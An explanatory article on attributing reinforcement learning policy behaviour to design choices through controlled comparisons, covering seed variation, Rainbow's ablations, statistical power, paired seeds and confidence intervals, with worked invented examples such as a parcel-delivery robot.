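# Attributing the behaviour of reinforcement learning policies to design choices through controlled comparisons

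## What a controlled comparison of trained policies measures

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. They choose the reward, the learning algorithm and the data, among other things, but nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance. When a trained system does something unexpected, it is often unclear which of those choices caused it. In a controlled comparison, researchers investigate this by repeating the training with one choice changed and everything else kept the same, then comparing how the trained systems behave.

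### Policies, rewards and training runs

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop between them: the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

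In an invented example, a robot carries a parcel across a grid from a depot to a door, one square per step. The shortest route takes 10 steps, the wheels sometimes slip, and an attempt ends without reward after 100 steps. Delivery earns 10 points, and the developer is considering a penalty of 0.1 points per step. With no discounting (γ = 1), a 10-step delivery and a 40-step delivery both return 10 points if there is no penalty. With the penalty, they return 9 and 6 points.

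The penalty is a *design choice*, meaning anything the developer sets about training. Each version of the setup is an *arm* of the comparison. Because one arm here is the other with a component removed, researchers would also call the comparison an *ablation*. A *training run* is one complete execution of training, and it produces one policy. Several parts of a run are random, such as the network's initial weights and the robot's exploratory moves. The computer generates these random values from a *random seed*, a number that determines the whole pseudo-random sequence.

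### PPO, GRPO and RLVR

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable otherwise. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. PPO also clips its objective so that once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further out brings no gain. This discourages large policy changes in a single update.

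Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and answers below it less probable. The standard version keeps PPO's clipping, so how to judge answers and how to limit updates remain separate design choices, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.

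Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is defined by the kind of reward it uses, not by its training algorithm, though developers often use GRPO. An automatic check, such as whether a final number is correct or a program passes its tests, sets the reward for each answer, typically 1 or 0. Training begins from an existing language model, called the *starting model*.

### The effect of a design choice

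The quantity that a controlled comparison estimates is

effect = E_U[ B(policy(d1, c, U)) ] − E_U[ B(policy(d0, c, U)) ]

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives nearly the same expression for simulations of an economy and calls it the average treatment effect, its usual name in statistics.

The symbols d1 and d0 stand for the two settings of the design choice, here a penalty of 0.1 and no penalty. The context, c, is everything that both arms share: the grid, the 10 points for delivery, the discount factor, the algorithm, the length of training and the software. It also includes the *hyperparameters*, numerical settings such as the learning rate that the developer picks before the run. U is training randomness, all the chance that enters a run, and policy(d, c, U) is the policy that training produces from d, c and U. B is the behaviour measure, a procedure that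 turns a policy into a number. E_U is the average over every value U could take, and so over every run the same setup could have produced. The effect is one arm's average minus the other's.

The context includes training details that are easy to overlook. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, complain that papers often omit details that can alter the outcome, such as the exact order of the training data or whether the optimizer kept its running record of past updates from one phase of training to the next.

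B, the behaviour being measured, need not be the return. In a comparison of rewards it should not be, because the same behaviour can score differently in each arm. A robot that takes the same 20-step route in both arms scores 10 points in one and 8 in the other. Steps per delivery is a fairer measure. The definition of B also includes when it is measured. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a single passage into the training text of language models. Fifty training steps later, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better than their twins at all eight seeds, but the effect had decayed by the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later.

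Nobody can run every possible U, so the developer settles for a few. Suppose she trains three policies per arm, tests each on 50 deliveries and gets these average numbers of steps, all of them invented:

| Seed | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 |
| Mean | 24 | 14 |

The estimated effect is 14 − 24, or 10 fewer steps per delivery. Using the same seeds in both arms does not change the quantity, since the differences within each row (−1, −22 and −7) also average −10. Sharma proves that it can make the estimate more precise if runs sharing a seed tend to give high or low results together.

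The spread within each column is *run-to-run variation*. With one run per arm, the developer might have compared 16 with 15 and concluded that the penalty lengthens routes, or compared 12 with 34 and concluded that it greatly shortens them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that such one-run comparisons assume that training recipe A a second time would give the same score. When only the seed was varied, scores differed between training runs, and this variation was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote.

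The column without a penalty varies more, as expected, because the return in that arm is the same for short and long routes, so early accidents of training can determine which the policy learns. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, observed something similar in a language model that had already learned to admit failed attempts. They repeated one GRPO setup 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, with a reward that depended only on success at the task. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490 across the runs, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Admission rates also varied when the seed was fixed. Six configurations that differed only in how the software split each batch of data for computation, which changes only the rounding of the arithmetic, gave rates from 0.186 to 0.848.

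*Evaluation noise*, unlike run-to-run variation, is the variation in one finished policy's results across repeated tests. If the developer retests the penalty policy from seed 3, wheel slip might change its 16 steps to 14 or 17. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this noise on a physical robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations, not from reward. When the same trained model was tested twice in blocks of ten attempts, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. More testing reduces evaluation noise but not run-to-run variation, because 50,000 test deliveries per policy would still leave three runs per arm of the comparison. Whether three runs are enough is a question of statistical power.

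### Two policies, a design choice, a mechanism

Three claims about the robot are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

"The penalty policy from seed 2 takes shorter routes than the no-penalty policy from seed 2" is a claim about two policies that are already trained. Running both on enough test deliveries will settle it, with no further training.

"The penalty shortens routes on average over runs" is a claim about a way of training rather than about a single trained policy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with laboratory rats. A trained agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings specified is like a subspecies, which no biologist would describe from one rat. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, likewise distinguish a model from the procedure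 that produced it. Researchers had published a great deal about BERT, a widely used language model, based on a single set of trained weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more sets with one procedure, varying the initial weights and the order of the data, so that others could check which findings hold for the procedure generally.

Even an average based on many training runs may describe few of the individual policies. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, to drive a simulated car up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and some agents reached −250.

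The table cannot establish why the penalty shortens routes. The penalty makes long routes earn less reward, but it also gives the robot feedback at every step instead of only at the door. Perhaps the policies trained with the penalty only learned faster, and the others would have caught up. Training both groups for much longer would help to tell these explanations apart. If the gap closed, faster learning would be the better explanation.

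Testing a mechanism usually takes another controlled comparison that changes the suspected cause. One of Cowling's policies almost never began to move. Its demonstrations opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the human operator did anything. Cowling retrained the policy on the same demonstrations with the pause cut off, and the failure to start disappeared. Feng and colleagues suspected that the penalty for a wrong answer also fell on the words in which the model admitted the error. Shielding those words from it raised the admission rate by 0.19 on average, though in a pilot of only three pairs of runs. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding reliably narrowed the spread between runs. So the mechanism may well affect how often models admit failure without explaining why retrained models differ so much.

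### Why retraining supports a causal claim, and how far

Suppose the developer had only one robot, trained with the penalty, and watched it drive straight to the door. The penalty might be the reason, but so might the discount factor, the layout of the grid or a lucky seed. The developer could not tell these explanations apart from the robot's behaviour alone, because there would be no robot trained in the same way without the penalty to compare it with. Borrowing robots from other laboratories would not help much, since developers who use a penalty may also use different code or train for longer than those who do not.

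The developer can produce the missing case by retraining. She sets the penalty by hand and leaves c alone, so the penalty is not confounded with any other difference between the arms. If the software is deterministic, she can also run seed 2 under both settings and see both outcomes, whereas a medical researcher can never see the same patient both with and without a drug. *Learned, Then Lost* requires the two runs in such a pair to match bit for bit until the intended change. Even a perfect pair gives the effect for only one seed, so estimating the average effect still requires several seeds.

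The argument fails if there is a *confounder*, a difference between the arms other than the intended change that could itself explain the result. Suppose the developer trained the penalty arm for two million steps and the other arm for only one million. The shorter routes might then come from the extra training, and running more seeds would only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined. Unequal tuning effort is a common confounder in published work. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that seems far superior to DQN on a simulated moon landing, until someone retunes DQN's hyperparameters for that task and DQN improves greatly.

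Sometimes changing the design choice itself introduces a confounder. Cowling varied the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 but kept the number of training steps constant, so a model trained on 200 demonstrations saw each recorded frame about one-seventeenth as often as a model trained on 12. Where success stops rising, the cause could be a true ceiling or too little training per example, and Cowling says the data cannot show which.

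Two design choices *interact* when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. A causal claim about either choice can still be valid, but it applies to fewer settings. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no penalty, a 10-step delivery returns about 6.3 points and a 40-step delivery about 1.4. Discounting already favours short routes, so adding the penalty changes little. The same experiment might then give averages of 14 steps without the penalty and 13 with it (invented figures again), an effect of −1 instead of −10. Both effects are correct, because they were measured at different discount factors.

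In Cowling's results, for example, the better model changed with the number of demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, a large pretrained model succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, while ACT, a model that learned the task from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40, while the pretrained model stayed near 70%. The size of ACT's lead at 100 demonstrations is uncertain, but a researcher who had stopped at 12 would have recommended the pretrained model without qualification. Cowling therefore limits the rankings to one task and one setup.

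Adding seeds does not show whether a result holds outside the conditions tested. Patterson and colleagues imagine a researcher who adds momentum, a running average of past updates, to a classic learning method. The researcher tests it on a small problem designed to make the original method diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit. With momentum set to 0.9, the new version diverges on every seed. The researcher can conclude with some confidence that it diverges on this problem at 0.9, but still does not know what happens at 0.1 or 0.99.

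## 2017–2018: differences produced by the random seed alone

Training a neural network by reinforcement learning was slow and expensive in 2017, so researchers rarely repeated it many times. In 2018, François-Lavet and colleagues noted that it had become common to judge an algorithm by its average over a few runs. The same constraint applied to controlled comparisons, including a very large ablation of an Atari-playing agent.

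### Rainbow's six removals

DQN learns to play video games from the pixels on the screen. It trains a network to predict the return of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six published extensions of DQN in one agent, then trained six more versions that each lacked one extension. They tested every version on 57 games, scoring random play as 0% and a human expert as 100%. The full agent's median score was 223%, against 79% for DQN.

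| Component removed | What it adds to DQN | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | More practice on past moves whose outcome the network predicted badly | Large drop in the median |
| Multi-step learning | Predictions based on several successive rewards instead of one | Large drop, early in training and at the end |
| Distributional learning | A prediction of the whole spread of returns, not only the average | No difference for 40 million frames, then lower scores |
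| Noisy networks | Exploration through random noise inside the network | Lower median, but small gains in some games |
| Dueling network | Separate estimates for the situation and for each action | No significant difference in the median |
| Double Q-learning | A correction for overestimated returns | Little difference in the median |

Hessel and colleagues concluded that all but one of the components brought clear benefits. This slightly overstates the result, because the median barely changed for two of them.

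The Rainbow paper does not state how many times each version was trained on each game. A full run on one game took about 10 days on one graphics processor (GPU), so training seven versions once on each of 57 games would take almost 11 years of GPU time. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours, but it assumes five runs per game because that number was customary.

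The main result does not depend much on the missing number. Rainbow did better than the versions without prioritized replay or multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. Each game had its own training runs, so the games serve as repetitions. If removing multi-step learning made no difference, Rainbow would score higher in about half the games, and the chance of it doing so in 53 or more would be below one in a billion. Claims about individual games are much weaker. Hessel and colleagues report that the dueling network helped in some games and hurt in others, but a component with no effect would produce the same pattern if each game had only one run.

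When two components do the same job, removing either one makes little difference, even if removing both would do a lot of damage. Removing components one at a time can therefore understate their importance. Double Q-learning may be an example of this kind of interaction. Adding it to plain DQN had raised the published median score from 79% to 117%, yet removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues suspect that the distributional component made up for its absence. That component could only represent returns between −10 and 10, and actual returns were often higher, so the cap may have counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. They expected double Q-learning to matter more with a wider range.

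Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the ablations on smaller tasks, which allowed 100 runs per arm on four control problems and 10 per arm on five miniature Atari games. The full combination was still the best overall, but removing distributional learning from Rainbow improved results on the car-and-hill problem and a miniature version of Seaquest. They also changed the formula DQN uses to penalize prediction errors, which is not on the list of six. Plain squared error did much better than the usual formula on all of these small tasks, and DQN with squared error sometimes outperformed the full Rainbow agent. Because they trained with a newer optimizer than the original DQN used, they warn that the choice of formula may interact with the choice of optimizer.

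### Ten runs of one setup

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update may move the policy. They then divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot return against training time, within each group.

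The two averages differed widely. A t-test, which compares the gap between two group means with the spread inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups have the same true mean. These groups did have the same true mean, because they came from the same setup. If they had been two arms of a published comparison, most readers would have attributed the gap to a design choice.

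The p-value is not very reliable. Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over the whole training curve, but neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. A run that leads after a million steps usually still leads a little later, since it is the same network with slightly more training. The experiment therefore contains only ten independent results, one per run, however many points each curve has. The averaged t and p are also inconsistent with each other. In a single test with five runs per group, t = −9.09 would give p ≈ 0.00002, while p = 0.0016 would require |t| ≈ 4.7.

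The result comes from a single split of ten runs into two groups of five. There are 126 such splits, so the probability of getting the most lopsided one at random is about 0.008. Any smaller p-value depends on the t-test's assumption that returns are normally distributed, which ten runs are too few to check. Henderson and colleagues also made such splits for two algorithms on two tasks but featured only TRPO on HalfCheetah in the main text, so a striking difference had more than one opportunity to arise by chance.

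These objections do not undermine the demonstration, because it needs only one example. Both groups used the same setup, so only chance can have separated their averages, and five runs per group were too few to prevent it. One split cannot show how often this happens. The risk probably varies considerably between setups. Over five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean return was 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 1,920 to 4,165 for PPO on HalfCheetah.

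### Code, architecture and reward scale

Henderson and colleagues also used their default settings to train TRPO in three public implementations. The table gives the mean return over five runs and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain that mean is.

| TRPO implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

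On HalfCheetah, the original code's lead over either alternative is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between rllab and OpenAI Baselines is about one and a half times its standard error and could well be due to chance. Baselines ranks last on HalfCheetah but roughly matches the original code on Hopper.

These results show that the name "TRPO" does not specify one arm of a comparison precisely enough. A researcher whose method beats a weak implementation of TRPO may be measuring the quality of the code. The results do not show which lines of code were responsible, because the implementations differed in several ways at once. For example, the rllab version estimated expected returns with a linear function, while the others used a neural network, and the optimizers for that estimate also differed. From 2020, other researchers traced similar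 performance differences in PPO to particular code-level optimizations.

Changes to the network also had inconsistent effects. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, its mean return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180. The same change seemed to help Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, raising its return from 4,198 to 5,579. They found that updates to PPO's larger network changed the policy about 33 times as much on average, and suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or clipping range at that size. Because the comparison kept settings that may have suited only the small network, it does not show that large networks hurt PPO in general.

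Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. If the parcel robot earned 0.1 points per delivery instead of 10, and its step penalty shrank in proportion, the shortest route would still score highest. Yet DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. Like PPO, DDPG has a critic, and the size of the rewards affects the size of the critic's errors and updates. The effects varied between tasks and depended on whether the network used layer normalization, which rescales its internal signals. Scale is therefore a possible confounder in any comparison of rewards, because two rewards that favour the same behaviour can still produce different policies.

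### Best runs and small averages

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven earlier papers. Two of the papers reported only their best runs, such as the top two or top five, and another averaged three runs.

Reporting only the best runs can make identical arms appear to differ. Suppose both arms have returns that follow a bell curve with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 (invented figures). The best two of five runs will average about 3,830. If a paper reports the best two runs from one arm and all five from the other, the first arm will appear about 830 points better. Applying the same rule to both arms does not always help, because selection raises the average more in the arm that varies more. If the second arm's standard deviation were 200, its best two runs would average about 3,170, about 660 points below the first arm's, even though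 the true means are equal. Selection can also hide a real effect. The best parcel robots from the two arms took 15 and 12 steps, a difference of only 3, while the averages differed by 10.

Averaging three runs per arm leaves more to chance than averaging ten, though it favours neither arm. If two identical arms have a standard deviation of 1,000 points across runs, their mean scores will differ by an average of about 650 points with three runs each and about 360 with ten. The error becomes systematic if researchers publish only the comparisons that came out well. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed how to choose the number of runs in advance.

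Researchers may also be tempted to report only the tasks that favour their algorithm. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, DDPG had the highest mean return of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, so a paper that reported only HalfCheetah would have made DDPG look like the best of the four.

Researchers can also choose which point in a run to report. Hessel and colleagues took Rainbow's final scores from the best snapshot saved during training. They retested that snapshot on new episodes, which guards against a lucky evaluation, but the score still describes the peak of training, not its end. Their ranking of the components is less affected because it relies mainly on whole learning curves. Reporting the peak instead of the end can reverse a comparison. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two GRPO runs of a small language model on school mathematics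 that differed only in seed. Seed 0 had the higher peak, with 55.3% correct against 53.6%, but then lost 3.3 points. Seed 1 peaked at the last step, so it finished ahead.

### The same practices in 2026

Researchers still remove components one at a time, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Rainbow's ranking, with the caveat that smaller tasks can reveal different interactions. Researchers have been slower to repeat their experiments with more seeds. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a study built on Rainbow, used three seeds on 14 games. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review of one area of simulated control, describes reporting a mean and standard deviation over 5 to 20 seeds as standard practice. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separately estimates how much of a score's variation comes from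 the training seed, the test maps and the randomness of evaluation. When results were summarised as a verdict on whether an agent had acquired the skill, which is common, most of the variation was evaluation noise, which takes a lot of compute to reduce through extra training runs.

In language-model training, where each run costs more, single runs are still easy to find. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports one run per configuration and states that its confidence intervals do not cover variation between runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares variants of GRPO, most trained once and three trained twice. For its preferred variant, it reports p = 0.00027, calculated from 21,342 pooled records of individual questions. Each arm still contains only two runs, which the paper acknowledges can only hint at the variance, so the p-value has much the same weakness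 as the one Henderson and colleagues averaged over a curve.

Some researchers repeat runs of their new method but not of the baseline. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports three extra runs of a new method, with a mean score of 64.18 and a standard deviation of 0.03, against a single GRPO result of 60.25. The gap is probably real, but the baseline's variation between runs is unknown.

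It has become easier to avoid reporting only the best run, if authors accept less impressive results. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports a mean of 64% across three GRPO runs on multi-step reasoning questions, although its best seed reached 72%. A rival training method scored 42%, so reporting only the best run would have widened the lead from 22 percentage points to 30.

The seed is not always a serious problem. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, three GRPO runs from the same starting model differed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of three tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, however, accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds over three runs, more than any change of data or recipe had produced. All three models still always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, so these runs could support a claim about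 the language of the reasoning but not about small gains in accuracy. The paper recommends measuring the variation between seeds before running any ablations, and its own measurement took one additional training run.

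## From 2018: how many training runs a comparison needs

Colas and colleagues begin their tutorial with two algorithms that they report perform the same. They trained each one five times on HalfCheetah, and the difference in return still passed both of the statistical tests they applied. A t-test gave p = 0.031, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

A false positive is a difference found between identical arms. Even when its assumptions hold, a test at the 5% level produces one in about one of every 20 such comparisons, and adding runs does not change that rate. More runs do reduce the risk of a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real effect. The *power* of a comparison is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers can calculate power in advance to choose the number of runs, but the sample size in that calculation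 has to be the number of training runs, not a larger count such as the number of evaluation episodes.

### The training run as the unit of evidence

Suppose a language model answers 90% of 20,000 test questions correctly. The standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for 200 questions. But all 20,000 results describe one policy. If accuracy varies between retrained policies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the longer test measures this policy precisely but leaves the average for its arm uncertain by about 5 points. A claim about a design choice concerns that average, so its sample size is the number of training runs, not the number of test questions or episodes.

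In *Why2Speak*, for example, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to follow a group conversation, write out its reasoning, and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. One reward gave 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The other added a 30% bonus when a correct decision would have been different with the reasoning cut short. The bonus was meant to make the decision depend more on the written reasoning.

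To measure how much the trained models' decisions depended on the content of their reasoning, Mendi and Bent edited the reasoning in two ways. They replaced all of it with neutral filler, or they kept the first half and cut the rest. The *dependence gap* is the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the cut. A positive gap suggests that the content of the reasoning influences the decision, beyond the presence of text. The starting model had a gap of 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126. Mendi and Bent trained three policies with each reward.

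| Reward | Run | Dependence gap | p-value within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | +0.046 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy only | 2 | −0.070 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy only | 3 | +0.110 | 0.00000025 |
| With bonus | 1 | +0.080 | 0.00012 |
| With bonus | 2 | +0.110 | 0.0000087 |
| With bonus | 3 | +0.063 | 0.0013 |

The p-values come from a McNemar test, which compares the two edits on the same conversations. All six are significant, and each is good evidence about the policy tested. But they don't show how the choice of reward affects the gap, because the accuracy reward produced both a significantly negative gap and a significantly positive one. With a single run per reward, the apparent effect of the bonus could have ranged from −0.047 to +0.180.

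A comparison of the rewards has only six observations. The means are 0.029 and 0.084, and the standard deviations are 0.091 and 0.024. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's version of the t-test when two arms may vary by different amounts. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (0.084 − 0.029) / √(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) ≈ 1.0

The test has about 2.3 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information there is about the spread, so p is about 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly −0.15 to +0.27.

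With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. The test compares the observed difference between the arms with the differences from every other way of dividing the same runs between them. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four runs per arm there are 70 divisions, and the minimum falls to 2/70, or about 0.029.

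Mendi and Bent rightly treat the run as the unit when they compare rewards, but six runs are too few to support their conclusion that the two rewards perform similarly. The interval includes an increase twice as large as the starting model's gap. The three results with the bonus lie closer together, but six runs are also too few to show whether the bonus makes training more consistent. If results under both rewards were normally distributed with the same true spread, sample variances this unequal would occur about one time in eight.

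Other null results have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a model trained on 15,607 selected examples scored 69.5%, and one trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0%. The paper concludes that data selection has no effect. It also reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs of a related setup. If that figure applies here, then with one run per arm the true effect could be as large as about 12 points in either direction.

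### The power formula

If each arm has n runs and results within an arm have standard deviation σ, each arm's mean has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at significance level α finds a difference when the estimate is more than z_α/2 standard errors from zero. For α = 0.05, z_α/2 is 1.96. If the true effect is Δ, the estimates scatter around Δ, and a fraction 1 − β of them lie above Δ minus z_β standard errors. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The comparison reaches that power when this lower point coincides with the test's threshold:

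Δ − z_β σ√(2/n) = z_α/2 σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language-model training on a few GPUs. The book reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. The last column below adds the chance of detecting the same gains with three runs per arm, assuming σ is known.

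| True gain | Runs per arm for 80% power | Power with three runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 23% |
| 3 points | 44 | 11% |
| 2 points | 99 | 8% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. According to one caption in the book, three runs are enough to defend a 5-point gain, but this contradicts both the formula and the caption's own table.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With σ = 5 and three runs per arm, a difference must exceed 8 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant estimate is at least four times the true size, and about one in eleven has the wrong sign.

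Verma warns that σ must be the standard deviation across independent runs. The variation between checkpoints of one run and the sampling error of the test set are different quantities. Estimates of σ from a handful of runs are unreliable. The Greek-language study's figure of 4.4 points came from three runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 5-point effect would require 4 runs per arm at the lower limit and 482 at the upper limit. The formula also ignores the uncertainty from estimating σ in the comparison itself. Using a t-test to account for this raises the 16 runs in the table to 17.

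When the arms vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ². If the bonus in *Why2Speak* really increases the dependence gap by 0.056, and the observed standard deviations are correct, the comparison would need 23 runs per arm for 80% power. At the reported two to three hours per run, doing all 46 runs in sequence would take four to six days.

The parcel-robot developer from the opening example also has too few runs. The two arms of her comparison differed by 10 steps on average, with standard deviations of 9.5 steps without the penalty and 2 with it. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.2. She would need about eight runs per arm to detect a true effect of 10 steps. Most of the uncertainty comes from the arm without the penalty, so an extra run there would reduce it more.

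Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. One of Verma's setups stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format, and its results varied about a third as much between runs as those of the 16-bit version. Because n depends on σ², the required number of runs fell from 56 to about 7. But the smaller experiment measures the effect in the 4-bit setup, and an interaction could make the effect different at 16 bits.

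### When sharing seeds helps

If both arms use the same seeds, a researcher can analyse the difference within each pair of runs. When both arms have standard deviation σ and the correlation between paired results is ρ, the differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of pairs needed is

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. If the correlation is zero, sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number. If it is negative, a paired comparison needs more runs than an unpaired one.

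Two policies trained with the same seed can have positively correlated results, because the seed may give both the same initial weights and the same order of training examples, so an unlucky start holds both back. The correlation can fade once the policies act differently, because the same random numbers then affect different situations. Changes to the network's shape also prevent the two policies from starting with identical weights.

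*Memory or a Clock?* trained two different networks on the same 30 seeds. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the two networks' results on the same seed were uncorrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or about 12 points. The confidence interval for the average difference implies almost exactly that, so sharing seeds barely made this comparison more precise.

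Pairing the runs by seed would slightly weaken the comparison for the parcel robot. Seed 2 gave the longest routes without the penalty and the shortest with it, and the correlation over the three seeds is about −0.6, so pairing moves the t-statistic from −1.8 to −1.6. Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom. With three seeds, a paired t-test requires |t| above 4.30, whereas an ordinary t-test on the same six runs requires 2.78.

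### Intervals, averages and rare failures

Unlike a p-value alone, a confidence interval shows which effect sizes remain plausible. The usual interval for an arm's mean is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n runs. As Patterson and colleagues note, the multiplier t for a 95% interval is 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten. The calculation assumes the results are roughly normally distributed.

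The bootstrap avoids that assumption. It draws n results at random from the n observed, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated means form the interval. To compare two arms, a researcher resamples each one separately and records the difference between their means. The method works badly with very few runs because it can only reuse the observed results. Three results allow only ten distinct resamples, and none has a mean outside the range of those results.

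Neither method can account for a kind of outcome that is absent from the sample. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task in which about 5% of runs go very badly. In one set of ten runs, all did well, and several of the 95% intervals calculated from them missed the true mean, which the bad runs pull down. Such sets are common, because there is a 60% chance that ten runs include no bad ones. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate mean. A researcher studying the failures themselves needs more, because there is still a 21% chance that 30 runs include no failures. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs.

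Safer intervals require more runs. The sample Bernstein interval, which relies on very weak assumptions, did contain the true mean in the PuddleWorld example, but it needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

A developer who plans to train once and use the resulting policy may care more about the range of individual outcomes than about the average. Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval* for this, a range meant to contain a stated share of all policies that the setup would produce. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval settles at the true spread rather than shrinking towards a single point as a confidence interval does. Without assumptions about the distribution, a developer needs 46 runs for the range from the lowest to the highest result to cover 90% of future policies with 95% confidence.

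In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for studies with only a few runs. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one extreme run has less influence. Patterson and colleagues object that the extreme runs may be the important ones. Some of their DQN agents flew away from the landing site in a simulated moon landing, and others learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. An interquartile mean can hide such failures. They consider it most useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible tasks would otherwise dominate the average. Using the interquartile mean makes little difference when results have no extreme values. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the average gap between the networks is 25.1 points with the ordinary mean and 24.3 with the interquartile mean.

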